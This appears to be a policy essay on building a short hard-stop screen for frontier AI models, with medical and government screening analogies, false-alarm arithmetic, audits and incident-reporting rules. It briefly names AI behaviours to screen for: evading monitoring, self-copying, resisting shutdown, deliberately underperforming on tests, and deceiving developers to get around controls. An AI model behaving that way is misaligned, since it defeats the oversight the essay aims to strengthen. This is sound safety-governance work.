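The first reading fits the sycophancy case better, since an ordinary pre-release test might well have been enough. The second fits the break-ins, but extending safeguards to internal training and testing would probably have helped more than lengthening the list of risks. Emotional reliance is harder to place because each conversation may do too little harm to count as a catastrophe, but the total across hundreds of millions of users could still be large.

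## Writing a short screen for frontier AI that keeps severe risks

Most model updates change little and specialists' time is limited, so a developer can use a short screen to pick out the models and updates that need a full assessment. The ten questions below illustrate what such a screen might contain. No developer uses this exact form, and the figures in its worked examples are invented.

Staff would answer the questions before anyone gives the model tools or internet access, even for a test, because the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins both involved models in internal use. They would answer them again before release. "More" means more than the last version that had a full assessment.

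| | Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is this a new model, or has anyone changed its training, tools, safeguards, permissions or users since its last full assessment? | Decides whether the other questions apply |
| 2 | Could it give more help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon? | The harm could be enormous and irreversible |
| 3 | Could it carry out more serious cyberattacks, alone or as many copies together? | Agents can achieve more together than alone |
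| 4 | Could it do more AI research without close supervision? | Faster research could bring other dangers forward |
| 5 | Could it evade monitoring, copy itself or resist shutdown more effectively? | This would weaken the response to every other risk |
| 6 | Could someone use it to manipulate large numbers of people more effectively? | OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for this |
| 7 | Could it do more small harms that add up to a severe total? | Definitions based on a single incident exclude these |
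| 8 | Will it have more access to the internet, passwords or important systems, or weaker safeguards, at any stage? | A model can do damage during a test |
| 9 | Is there a reason to distrust the evidence for these answers, such as a tester's unresolved doubts? | A model may do badly on a test deliberately |
| 10 | Could it cause severe harm in a way not covered above? | The list is probably incomplete |

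A no to question 1 ends the screen. Questions 2 to 9 are hard-stop items, so a single yes or "cannot rule out" leads to a second stage of detailed questions. If those don't resolve the concern, the model goes to a full assessment. Nobody can rule out every unknown danger, so question 10 flags the model only if somebody can describe how the harm might happen.

A much more capable new model will almost certainly get at least one yes, as it should. The screen is more useful for updates, small models and new uses of old models.

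### Deciding when the screen applies

Several existing forms start with questions about whether the form applies. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built an online questionnaire to help companies work out which rules of the EU's AI Act apply to their systems. Users first answer questions about location, exemptions such as military use, and whether the product counts as AI. They then reach the questions about prohibited and high-risk uses.

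Schnitzer and colleagues tried the questionnaire on 78 employees of a large company. They watched 11 use it on real projects, and the other 67 used it alone. The employees had trouble interpreting the Act's legal definitions and scope, though explanations and examples helped. A developer should therefore test the wording of its first question as carefully as the rest. If staff cannot tell whether a change counts, they should carry on with the screen.

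The Australian government uses a broad entry condition. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a government use of AI is in scope if it meets any one of five criteria. These include that use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm, and that the public might deal with the AI without a human reviewing its output. Incidental uses, such as grammar checkers, are out of scope. This broad condition is safer than the one in the CATCH head-injury rule, which requires a child to already have certain symptoms, because staff have to consider what could go wrong as well as what has happened.

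Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version prevents small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a developer screens only updates that improve a dangerous ability by more than 10% over the previous version. Ten updates that each improve it by 5% would all avoid screening, yet together they would improve it by 63%. If each were compared with the last fully assessed version instead, the second update would already exceed the limit.

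OpenAI has a similar rule for its reports to European regulators. Every six months, it considers whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last one, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The first exemption measures change from the last report update, so small improvements add up until they count as a material change. The second is easier to abuse unless the company specifies which risks it compared.

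### Why one yes has to be enough

Suppose a developer screens models with ten yes-or-no questions about danger, gives one point for each yes, and looks more closely at any model that scores 3 or more. A model that could help someone start a pandemic but raises no other concern scores 1 and passes. Giving the weapons question three points would solve the problem, but only by making it a hard-stop item, where a single yes triggers a closer look.

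Canada's government uses a total score to rate automated systems that make or support official decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Twenty of them, worth at most 52 points, concern the system's impact on matters such as rights, health and the environment. A system with the worst possible answer to all twenty, and no points elsewhere, would score 31%. The form rates anything from 26% to 50% as "moderate impact". Good safeguards could reduce the score by 15%, to 26%, which is barely above "little to no impact".

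Real systems with such severe effects would probably score points elsewhere too, such as for using personal data. Departments also answer every question whatever the score, and use the total to decide which safeguards they need rather than as a screen. Adding up answers makes sense if several moderate problems can combine to make a system riskier. But a developer should not let good answers about data quality cancel out a bad one about mass casualties.

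Australian officials instead rate each kind of risk separately, and the Digital Transformation Agency requires them to use the highest rating as the overall one. One medium rating therefore rules out approval based on the short form alone. According to the agency's *Threshold assessment outcome*, officials must then complete the full assessment, change the project until every risk is low, or abandon it.

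Hard stops can miss a model about which staff have several small doubts, none of which is enough for a yes. Each of the changes that made GPT-4o sycophantic had looked beneficial on its own. Question 9, on unresolved doubts, partly covers this. A developer could also require a second stage if staff record three or more minor concerns.

### Counting "cannot rule out" as yes

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff who cannot answer a question to select the option with the lowest score, while Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells staff to choose the higher rating if they are uncertain or disagree. Under the Canadian rule, a department that has not looked for a problem can get a lower score than one that has looked for it and found it. The 16 questions about data in the Canadian screen alone are worth up to 55 points, almost a third of the total.

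The ASQ suicide screen cautiously counts a patient who does not answer a question as positive. OpenAI gives a good reason for similar caution with frontier models. It treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a minimum estimate, because people may later get more out of the same model with better tools or prompts. A low score on a single test therefore doesn't justify answering "no" to a screening question.

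However, "cannot rule out" needs a workable standard. Staff could answer "no" based on evidence, without being certain. The evidence could be, for example, test results well below a level chosen in advance or a clear reason why the model lacks the ability. Staff would not need a laboratory study to show that a small model that only transcribes speech cannot design a virus. They should write down their evidence so that someone else can check it.

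### Asking detailed questions only when they matter

One broad question can cover many risks. In the pilot version of the Australian form, set out in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Purpose and expected benefits*, one short question covered harm to individuals, communities, groups, organisations and the environment. But the answer to a broad question is often too vague to act on, so the screen needs a bank of detailed questions that staff see only after a worrying answer.

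A yes to the cyberattack question, for instance, could open these:

- Which systems did the model break into during tests, and how well defended were they?
- Did it have help from a human or from other agents?
- Has anyone tested many copies working together?
- What prevents it from reaching real systems during further tests?

If each of the eight hard-stop questions led to eight detailed ones, the bank would contain 64 detailed questions. With a 2% false-alarm rate for each hard-stop question, staff would answer about 11 questions on average for a harmless update, compared with 74 if they answered every question.

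The Computerized Adaptive Screen for Suicidal Youth (CASSY), a well-tested medical screen for emergency patients aged 12 to 17, asks each patient a short set of questions from a large bank. A computer chooses each question based on the patient's earlier answers and stops when the estimate of risk is precise enough.

King, Brent and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Development and Validation of the Computerized Adaptive Screen for Suicidal Youth*, started with 92 questions and dropped those only weakly linked to overall risk, leaving 72. Every patient answers three of the four ASQ questions. In a simulation using patients' complete answers, the screen used 11 questions on average and never more than 21. Eleven questions took a typical patient 84 seconds, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.94 with scores from the full question bank.

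King and colleagues also followed 2,754 new patients for three months, during which 165 attempted suicide. CASSY had flagged 82.4% of the patients who attempted suicide and cleared 72.5% of those who did not. In the group used to develop the screen, the same cut-off had cleared 80% of patients who did not attempt suicide, so it raised false alarms more often among the new patients. The researchers lost touch with about 30% of the patients they meant to follow.

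Two years later, *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* (Brent, Horowitz and colleagues, 2023) compared CASSY with the full ASQ in nearly all of the same patients, using a lower cut-off for CASSY that raised its sensitivity.

| Screen | Patients who attempted suicide flagged, of 163 | Other patients flagged, of 2,577 |
|---|---|---|
| ASQ (four questions) | 155 | 1,062 |
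| CASSY (about 11 questions) | 154 | About 920 |
| ASQ's question on thoughts of suicide in the past week | 133 | 704 |

CASSY found almost exactly as many of these patients as the ASQ, with about 140 fewer false alarms. The comparison slightly favours CASSY because the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best in these patients. CASSY's overall accuracy was clearly better than the ASQ's only for patients with psychiatric symptoms. King, Harness and colleagues (2025) point out in *Suicide Prevention in Youth* that the ASQ is also free, while hospitals need tablets and a paid licence for CASSY.

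The single question in the last row and the four ASQ questions together both had an area under the curve of about 0.77, but the single question would have missed 30 patients who attempted suicide, compared with 8 for all four.

An adaptive screen can also leave out questions without anybody deciding to cut them. CASSY chooses questions by how much they would reveal about suicide risk. In the data used to set it up, it never chose 20 questions, including those about sexual abuse, being hit by family members and misusing opioids. This doesn't matter much for predicting suicide attempts, but the screen would not have helped a hospital that also wanted to find abused children. An AI developer should therefore ask the hard-stop questions every time, as King and colleagues did with their three fixed questions, and adapt only the detailed ones.

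### Leaving room for unlisted risks

Few safety frameworks describe a way to find new kinds of danger, and asking an open-ended question is an easy way to start. The Digital Transformation Agency advises officials with very complex or novel projects to consider effects that its form does not cover, and asks them to report any gaps they find. The reports are important because an answer recorded only on one project's form will not help the next team.

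Busy staff will usually write "none" under an open question, so they need something to prompt them. *RiskLens* (2026) presents a tool that uses past AI incidents to help people plan a risk assessment. Participants drew diagrams of their approach before and after using it, and rated their own plans for qualities such as novelty and completeness. Those ratings can show whether participants found the tool helpful, but not whether they identified dangers that later proved real. A developer could use the same idea by showing staff three recent incidents and asking how the new model might cause something like each of them.

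Any of the testers, security staff or outside experts should also be able to answer yes, because they may have noticed things that the person filling in the screen did not.

Some risks will still be off the list on purpose. A written register can record why, who is responsible for each one and what would bring it back. These entries are invented:

| Excluded risk | Reason | Owner | Reconsider if |
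|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | A separate security review covers it | Head of security | The review is late or its scope changes |
| Copyright disputes | Costly but not a severe harm | Head of legal | A dispute could affect critical services |
| Job losses | One update rarely changes the total much | Chief economist | A model could replace most workers in an occupation |

When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. It also promises to publish its reasons for important changes to its governance framework within 30 days. It would be useful for companies to do the same for risks they decide not to track. Stelling and colleagues note that without published reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment.

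The owner should be a named person with enough authority to reopen the question. Companies may have trouble finding one. In Stelling and colleagues' comparison of twelve frameworks, the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%.

### How many hard stops a screen can carry

Each hard-stop question adds false alarms. If *k* independent questions each wrongly flag a share *f* of harmless releases, the share that at least one question flags is:

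false alarms = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If each question has a 2% false-alarm rate, a screen with ten questions flags 18% of harmless releases, and one with twenty flags 33%. The next table uses the same formula to give the largest number of questions a developer can ask while keeping this share within a chosen limit.

| False alarms per question | Limit of 10% | Limit of 20% | Limit of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
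| 1% | 10 questions | 22 questions | 35 questions |
| 2% | 5 questions | 11 questions | 17 questions |
| 5% | 2 questions | 4 questions | 6 questions |

Halving the false alarms per question roughly doubles the number of questions a screen can include. A developer with too many false alarms should therefore try to improve the wording before cutting any questions.

In practice, answers to the questions will not be independent. In Brent and colleagues' data, between 23% and 31% of patients who did not attempt suicide answered yes to each ASQ question. If their answers had been independent, 72% of these patients would have said yes at least once, but 41% did, because the same patients tended to say yes to several questions. An AI screen would probably have less overlap, since its questions cover different dangers, but a large jump in a model's general ability could produce several yes answers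 at once.

The burden also depends on what happens after a positive result. *The Cost of Universal Suicide Risk Screening for Adolescents in Emergency Departments* puts the average cost of using CASSY at $5.77 per patient, mostly for staff time spent evaluating those who screened positive. The average was $2.60 for patients who came for reasons other than their mental health or behaviour.

A second stage can reduce this cost considerably. Suppose a full assessment takes 40 person-days, while a specialist can go through the detailed questions in two and resolve 80% of the false alarms. For every 100 harmless releases, the work would be:

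| Hard-stop questions | Releases flagged | Without a second stage | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 732 person-days | 183 person-days |
| 20 | 33 | 1,330 person-days | 332 person-days |

A screen with twenty questions and a second stage takes less than half as much work as one with ten questions and no second stage. If every alarm led straight to a full assessment, a developer with frequent updates might struggle to justify even ten questions, but with a second stage, 15 to 20 looks manageable. An eleventh question would add about 16 person-days per 100 harmless releases, which is little if it has a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe. The developer can decide close cases by comparing the added work with the expected harm the question would prevent.

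The second stage can also miss dangerous models, though. If the screen flags 95% of dangerous models and the specialist sends 95% of those on, about 90% reach a full assessment. The specialist should therefore be able to clear a model only by resolving the concern that led to the flag, not because the model looks good in other ways.

### Government triage forms in use

Governments have more experience with two-stage forms than AI developers do, but they use them for projects such as a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. By 15 December 2026, Australian agencies must assess every use of AI that the government's policy covers. The Digital Transformation Agency's form has twelve sections, and a project whose risks are all low can finish after the first four. Any medium or high rating leads to the other eight.

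The agency tested an earlier draft in 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that 21 government bodies assessed 43 uses of AI:

- 22 finished at the short first stage.
- 14 went further, including some low-risk ones that staff continued as an exercise.
- For the other seven, the agencies did not report which type of assessment they had done.

Nearly 90% of survey respondents said the form took no more than five working days to fill in, but one reported more than 20. About two-thirds said the form had helped them find risks that existing procedures would have missed. None of the 14 longer assessments was complete by the end of the pilot, so there is little evidence about how well the second stage works.

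Only two projects received a high rating, possibly because most agencies were trying simple, cautious uses. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that staff unfamiliar with AI may also have rated some riskier projects as low. The pilot examined how easy the form was to use but didn't check whether the ratings were right, so its results don't show whether staff underrated any projects.

Other governments have adopted a similar structure. AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments* recommends a toolkit from the country's statistics agency that starts with a threshold assessment and has a longer questionnaire for higher-risk cases. New South Wales has released a spreadsheet that sorts government AI projects by risk. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the state government says the spreadsheet cuts assessment time from days to under 30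 minutes. Saving that time is valuable only if the faster assessment still finds the dangerous projects, and its speed isn't evidence that it does.

Researchers have proposed tools for both stages. *TAI Scan Tool* (2025) describes a quick checkbox classification under the EU's AI Act, followed by a fuller assessment based mostly on written answers. Only systems not classed as prohibited or high-risk in the first stage can go on to the second. That may suit a legal compliance tool, but a safety screen should send high-risk systems on to the fuller assessment.

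*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) provides a better model for the long stage. Assessors use a workbook to go through a list of possible dangers, describe how each could cause harm, and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. The results include a grid that counts scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, so unlikely catastrophes are counted separately instead of being averaged with other scenarios. The assessors also record their assumptions and calculations, which lets others challenge them.

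### Gaming the answers

A team that wants to release its model has a reason to answer no to the screening questions. It could also leave out some of the ways people will use the model. Australian officials may change a project until its risks are low. This helps if they remove the dangerous feature, but not if they only rewrite the description.

No published study seems to measure how often people deliberately game AI risk forms, but existing forms do have safeguards. In Australia, a second official must review the recommendation and agree that a full assessment is unnecessary. An AI developer could require the same from someone who is outside the team that built the model and whose bonus does not depend on the release date. Internal auditors could also check the answers, but seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored 0% for involving them.

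Requiring evidence for each "no" would make the screen harder to game. Without it, a developer could tick a box in good faith without knowing the answer, as merchants can with the SAQ A condition on script attacks. The hard-stop questions have to stay the same, but varying the detailed questions might also help by making it harder for teams to prepare stock replies. King and colleagues suggest that patients who take CASSY repeatedly will see different questions, so they cannot just repeat their old answers.

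The model itself may also game the screen by deliberately doing badly in tests. Question 9 deals with this only if someone notices, so testers should look for signs of it before relying on a low score.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

If most alarms are false, staff may stop taking them seriously. Suppose one release in 200 is dangerous, and a screen with ten hard-stop questions flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 18% of the others. Only about one alarm in 41 would be real. After a year of false alarms, a busy reviewer could easily dismiss the next one without reading it. OpenAI's staff let the hacking evaluation continue after a security alert, although one decision doesn't show they had grown used to false alarms.

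A second stage also helps here. If it clears 80% of the false alarms and passes on 95% of the real ones, about one in ten of the cases that reach a full assessment will be dangerous. The developer can also send each question's alarms to a different specialist. If each question has a false-alarm rate of 2%, each specialist would see only about two false alarms per 100 releases.

A developer should be careful about removing a question just because it has never flagged a release. If a hazard affects one release in 1,000, even a question that works perfectly has a 90% chance of flagging none of 100 releases.

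### Questions nobody can answer yet

Counting "cannot rule out" as yes causes trouble when no good test exists. Staff at a company such as OpenAI, which has no settled test for manipulation, might have to answer "cannot rule out" to question 6 for every model. The screen would then flag every model, whatever the answers to the other questions.

One solution is to ask about what staff can observe. They may not know how persuasive a model is, but they do know whether it will remember conversations, contact people first or run thousands of social media accounts. These facts show where manipulation could do the most damage, although they do not measure manipulation directly.

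Another option is to let one full assessment cover several releases. A developer could study manipulation once, add temporary safeguards such as monitoring, and use the result for later models until an agreed date or until their abilities or uses change. The answer would remain "cannot rule out", but staff would not have to repeat inconclusive work for every minor update. The register should record this arrangement with its owner and expiry date so it doesn't become a permanent exemption.

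A developer could save time by dropping the question until a better test exists, which is reasonable if the possible harm is modest. But if the harm could be catastrophic, the developer would be clearing models because it knows too little about the danger.

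## Checking the models a screen has cleared

When a developer drops the question about manipulation from its screen, its records stop showing worrying answers on the subject, however manipulative its models become. Staff look closely only at the models the screen flags, so they learn about its false alarms but not its misses. As a result, they keep finding reasons to cut questions and rarely find one to add any.

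Evidence that a screen has missed a severe risk has to come from outside the screen. A developer can fully examine some of the cleared models, learn from incidents, or ask people to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

### Random and targeted audits

An audit of cleared cases is a full examination of some of the cases a screen let through, to find what it missed. If a share *r* of the cleared cases is dangerous, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one of them is:

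chance = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

| Dangerous share of cleared cases | Chance that 300 random audits find one | Random audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 99.8% | about 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

Random audits work well when misses are common. But if only one cleared case in 1,000 is dangerous, 300 audits will probably find nothing, and 3,000 may be impractical. At 40 person-days each, the invented figure used earlier for a full assessment, 3,000 audits would keep 500 people busy for about a year. The table's figures also depend on auditors recognising every dangerous case they examine. If they recognise only 80%, the number of audits needed rises from 3,000 to about 3,700.

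Audits for rare misses should target suspicious cases. Suppose a screen has cleared 100,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous and 5,000 look suspicious. If 50 of the dangerous cases are among the suspicious ones, the rate of dangerous cases in that group is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all cleared cases. Auditing a random 300 of the suspicious cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous case.

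The gain depends on how accurate the suspicions are. If the suspicious group held only 20 of the 100 dangerous cases, 300 audits would have a 70% chance of finding one. If it held five, auditing that group would be no better than picking models at random, and the chance would fall back to 26%.

Targeted audits also don't examine the other 50 dangerous cases, which may involve a danger that nobody suspects. A developer can look for such dangers by mixing targeted and random audits. With 250 targeted audits and 50 random ones, the chance of finding at least one dangerous case is still 92%.

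For an AI model, grounds for suspicion might include:

- a test score just below the level that triggers a closer look
- a "no" with little evidence behind it
- disagreement among the staff who filled in the screen
- new tools or a new kind of user since the model was cleared

The audit has to go beyond the screen's own questions and tests, because repeating them would repeat their omissions.

### When there are only a few dozen models

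These numbers suit hospitals better than AI companies. Suppose developers have cleared 40 frontier models, and two are dangerous. A random audit of ten has a 44% chance of including at least one of them. If the true rate of dangerous models among those cleared is 1 in 1,000, there is a 4% chance that any of the 40 is dangerous, so even auditing all of them would probably find nothing.

A clean result would also be weak evidence about later models. By the rule of three, even after 40 audits without a miss, it is plausible that about 7% of similar models are dangerous. The audits would still be useful, because each one gives the developer information about a model that people are using.

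There are so few frontier models that sampling saves little work, and a developer should fully assess every new one. Auditing a sample is more useful for updates and smaller versions, which are more numerous and more likely to pass the screen. Developers could also pool their results, since a danger that one company finds in a cleared model may well exist in its competitors' models.

Developers can also audit what models do. A single model may carry out millions of tasks, so a developer can easily draw 3,000 at random and have people examine them. This can reveal misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. The audit gives weaker evidence about what the model could do with different tools or if an attacker used it, because the 3,000 tasks all come from the ways people already use it.

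### How CATCH became CATCH2

The CATCH head-injury rule shows how checking cleared cases can improve a screen, and what drawbacks the improvement can have. In *Validation and refinement of a clinical decision rule* (2018), Osmond, Klassen and colleagues tested the rule's seven questions on 4,060 children at nine Canadian emergency departments. They told doctors to ignore the rule and use their own judgement to decide whom to scan.

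Doctors scanned 1,417 of the children and sent the other 2,643 home. Nurses telephoned those families after 14 days to ask about headaches, memory, seizures and daily activities. They called 20 children back, and 19 had a scan, all of which were normal. This was a cheap check on everybody, with a full examination only for the few who gave cause for concern. (The researchers excluded another 434 children who had no scan and whose families they could not reach.)

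CATCH would have cleared five children with a brain injury, two of whom needed surgery or a breathing tube. The researchers found no injuries through the telephone calls, so they learned of all five from scans that doctors had ordered even though the rule did not call for them. If the doctors had followed the rule, the researchers would have had to rely on the calls to find these children.

Doctors had also recorded 15 findings for each child, including several that were not in the rule, so the researchers could look for a question that would have identified the children the rule missed. They added one, on whether the child had vomited at least four times, and named the new version CATCH2.

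| | CATCH | CATCH2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged children who needed surgery or a breathing tube, of 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Flagged children with a brain injury on a scan, of 197 | 192 | 196 |
| All flagged children, of 4,060 | 1,754 (43%) | 2,214 (55%) |

The new question, about vomiting, raised sensitivity for the most serious cases from 91.3% to 100%, and for all brain injuries from 97.5% to 99.5%. It also flagged 460 more children, or 115 for each extra brain injury found. It flags many uninjured children because vomiting is common among them too, and 20% of them had vomited at least four times. Doctors had scanned only 35% of the children, so a hospital that followed CATCH2 strictly might scan more children than before.

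The perfect score overstates how well CATCH2 works, since the researchers chose the question that worked best on these same children. With only 23 serious cases, the lower confidence limit is also just 85.2%. The question helped in new patients too, but less. Among the Scandinavian children, Wickbom and colleagues found that CATCH2 missed four significant injuries, two fewer than CATCH. The two children whom only CATCH2 identified were two-year-old boys who had vomited at least four times. One had fallen less than a metre and had bleeding between his skull and the lining of his brain. CATCH2 recommended scans for 29.9% of the children, and CATCH for 26.1%.

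The revision did not change the rule's entry conditions, so CATCH2 has the same dangerous gap for children without the required symptoms. The Canadian study could not have revealed this gap because it enrolled only children who met those conditions. An AI developer that audits only the models its screen covers would likewise miss problems in the others, so some audits should include models the developer considered out of scope.

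The revision was also slow. The Canadian study enrolled its last children in December 2009, and CATCH2 appeared in July 2018. If an AI developer took that long to correct a screen, the models it was meant for would no longer be in use.

### What developers have to report

Incidents can reveal a miss without anyone having to pick the right model to audit. California's reporting duty comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Developers of frontier models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

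- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

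Only the last can cover a near miss, an event that could have done serious harm but did not. Near misses matter because they are usually more common than serious harm. If one dangerous event in 20 does serious harm, a state that receives reports only of serious harm will miss an average of 19 warnings before its first report.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the details. This protects trade secrets, but a developer may struggle to tell from the summary which question its own screen lacks.

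The law provides no direct way for these reports to change the list of risks. California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine whom the law covers. It has no such duty for the definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, which determine which harms count. Large developers must review their own frameworks at least once a year, and the law leaves it to them to draw lessons from the reports.

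European law also focuses on serious harm. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models commit to reporting serious incidents, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The AI Act does not define an ordinary "incident" or require anyone to report one (European Commission draft guidelines, 2025). According to act legal, the Commission still wants companies to keep records before anything serious happens, because early signs are scattered and easily lost.

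The American government may collect more reports of near misses. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a federal AI task force is planning a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards), all of which can happen without injuring anyone. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so companies might be able to decide for themselves what to report.

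Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. In aviation, by contrast, the sole purpose of reporting under European Union law is to prevent accidents, "not to attribute blame or liability". People are more likely to admit a near miss if they don't expect to be punished. But a company that faces no consequences may wait months to tell anyone, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. A sensible compromise would be to penalise late or missing reports and treat prompt ones leniently.

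### What the promised auditors will check

Outside auditors could find misses that a company would rather not look for. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
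- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks this
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

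An auditor who checks only a company's controls could confirm that it ran every test on its list, recorded the results correctly and followed its own rules, yet learn nothing about a danger that the list leaves out. The accord would do more to reveal such omissions if auditors could choose some cleared models, run their own tests on them and report the results to the board committee. The companies have not yet hired all their auditors, so they could still write this into the contracts.

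An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so they would have had the same limitation. The final law doesn't require these audits, but large developers must explain how they use outside assessors and, when they release a model, to what extent outsiders were involved.

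### Looking for unlisted dangers

Incident reports come too late when a danger does irreversible harm the first time. Stelling and colleagues argue that aviation and similar industries could improve gradually by learning from accidents, but that AI developers may not get that chance. Developers therefore also need to search for dangers before they cause harm, but few safety frameworks commit them to doing so.

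Red-teamers usually try to make a model do something on a list, such as help with a weapon, but they can also work without a list, which is called open-ended red-teaming. A developer might give people from different professions a week with a model and ask each for the worst thing they could get it to do. Staff would then assign each finding that fits no tracked category to someone who decides whether it needs its own test.

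There is little direct evidence of how much such checks find. The best example in their favour may be the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o's sycophantic update. The Canadian doctors, who found five injuries by looking beyond the seven questions, are a less direct example. In both cases experienced people noticed something the list had left out, but neither case shows how many dangers such people overlook.

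A developer can estimate that by having two teams search the same model separately. If one team finds *A* dangers, the other finds *B*, and *C* of these are the same, then:

estimated total = *A* × *B* ÷ *C*

Suppose one team finds 12 dangers and the other finds 10, with six in common. The estimated total is 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. If only two were in common, the estimated total would be 60, of which they would have found 20. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every danger is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious dangers, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

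The developer could also plant a harmless but unusual behaviour in a test model and see whether the testers find it. This would show how thorough the testers are, but only for behaviours that someone could think of.

### Rules for bringing a risk back

Finding a risk that the screen missed is useful only if it changes the screen. The register of excluded risks should therefore state from the start what would bring each one back into consideration, because people will be tempted to explain away an incident after it happens. The four triggers below would be enough for most risks. The examples are invented and concern manipulation.

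| Trigger | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident at any developer | Someone uses an AI model to swing a national election | The question returns immediately |
| Near miss at any developer | A company stops such a campaign a week before the vote | The question returns within 30 days unless the risk's owner publishes a reason why not |
| New capability result | In a trial, a model changes twice as many minds as professional campaigners do | The question returns before the next release |
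| Fixed review date | Twelve months have passed since the removal | The question returns unless the owner makes the case for leaving it out again |

Incidents at other companies should count, since no single developer has enough models to learn only from its own mistakes. "Near miss" also needs a definition, or staff will disagree about which events qualify. It could mean an event that would have caused severe harm if one more safeguard had failed.

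OpenAI already has rules that resemble some of these. For models covered by European law, it updates its risk report if a serious incident, a material change in a model's abilities or a riskier use undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. It also reviews its whole governance framework at least once every 12 months, taking account of new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. But these rules only trigger a review. They do not specify, for example, what would lead OpenAI to set a threshold for manipulation, so it could hold a review every year and never add one. Under the rules in the table, the question would be reopened unless somebody argued successfully against reopening it.

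Rules like these can also make a screen too long. Every company has incidents, and if each one adds a permanent question, the short screen will eventually become as long as the one it replaced. A restored question should therefore stay for a fixed period, perhaps two years, after which the developer compares its false alarms with the expected harm it prevents. A serious incident is a strong reason to ask the question again, but the question can still add many flags. CATCH2, for example, flagged 460 extra children.

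The developer will make better decisions at the review date if it keeps collecting evidence until then. It could keep asking the removed question for one release in five and record the answer without letting it affect the decision, unless the answer reveals an obvious danger. The Canadian researchers could add the vomiting question only because doctors had been recording how often each child vomited, even though the rule did not ask for it.
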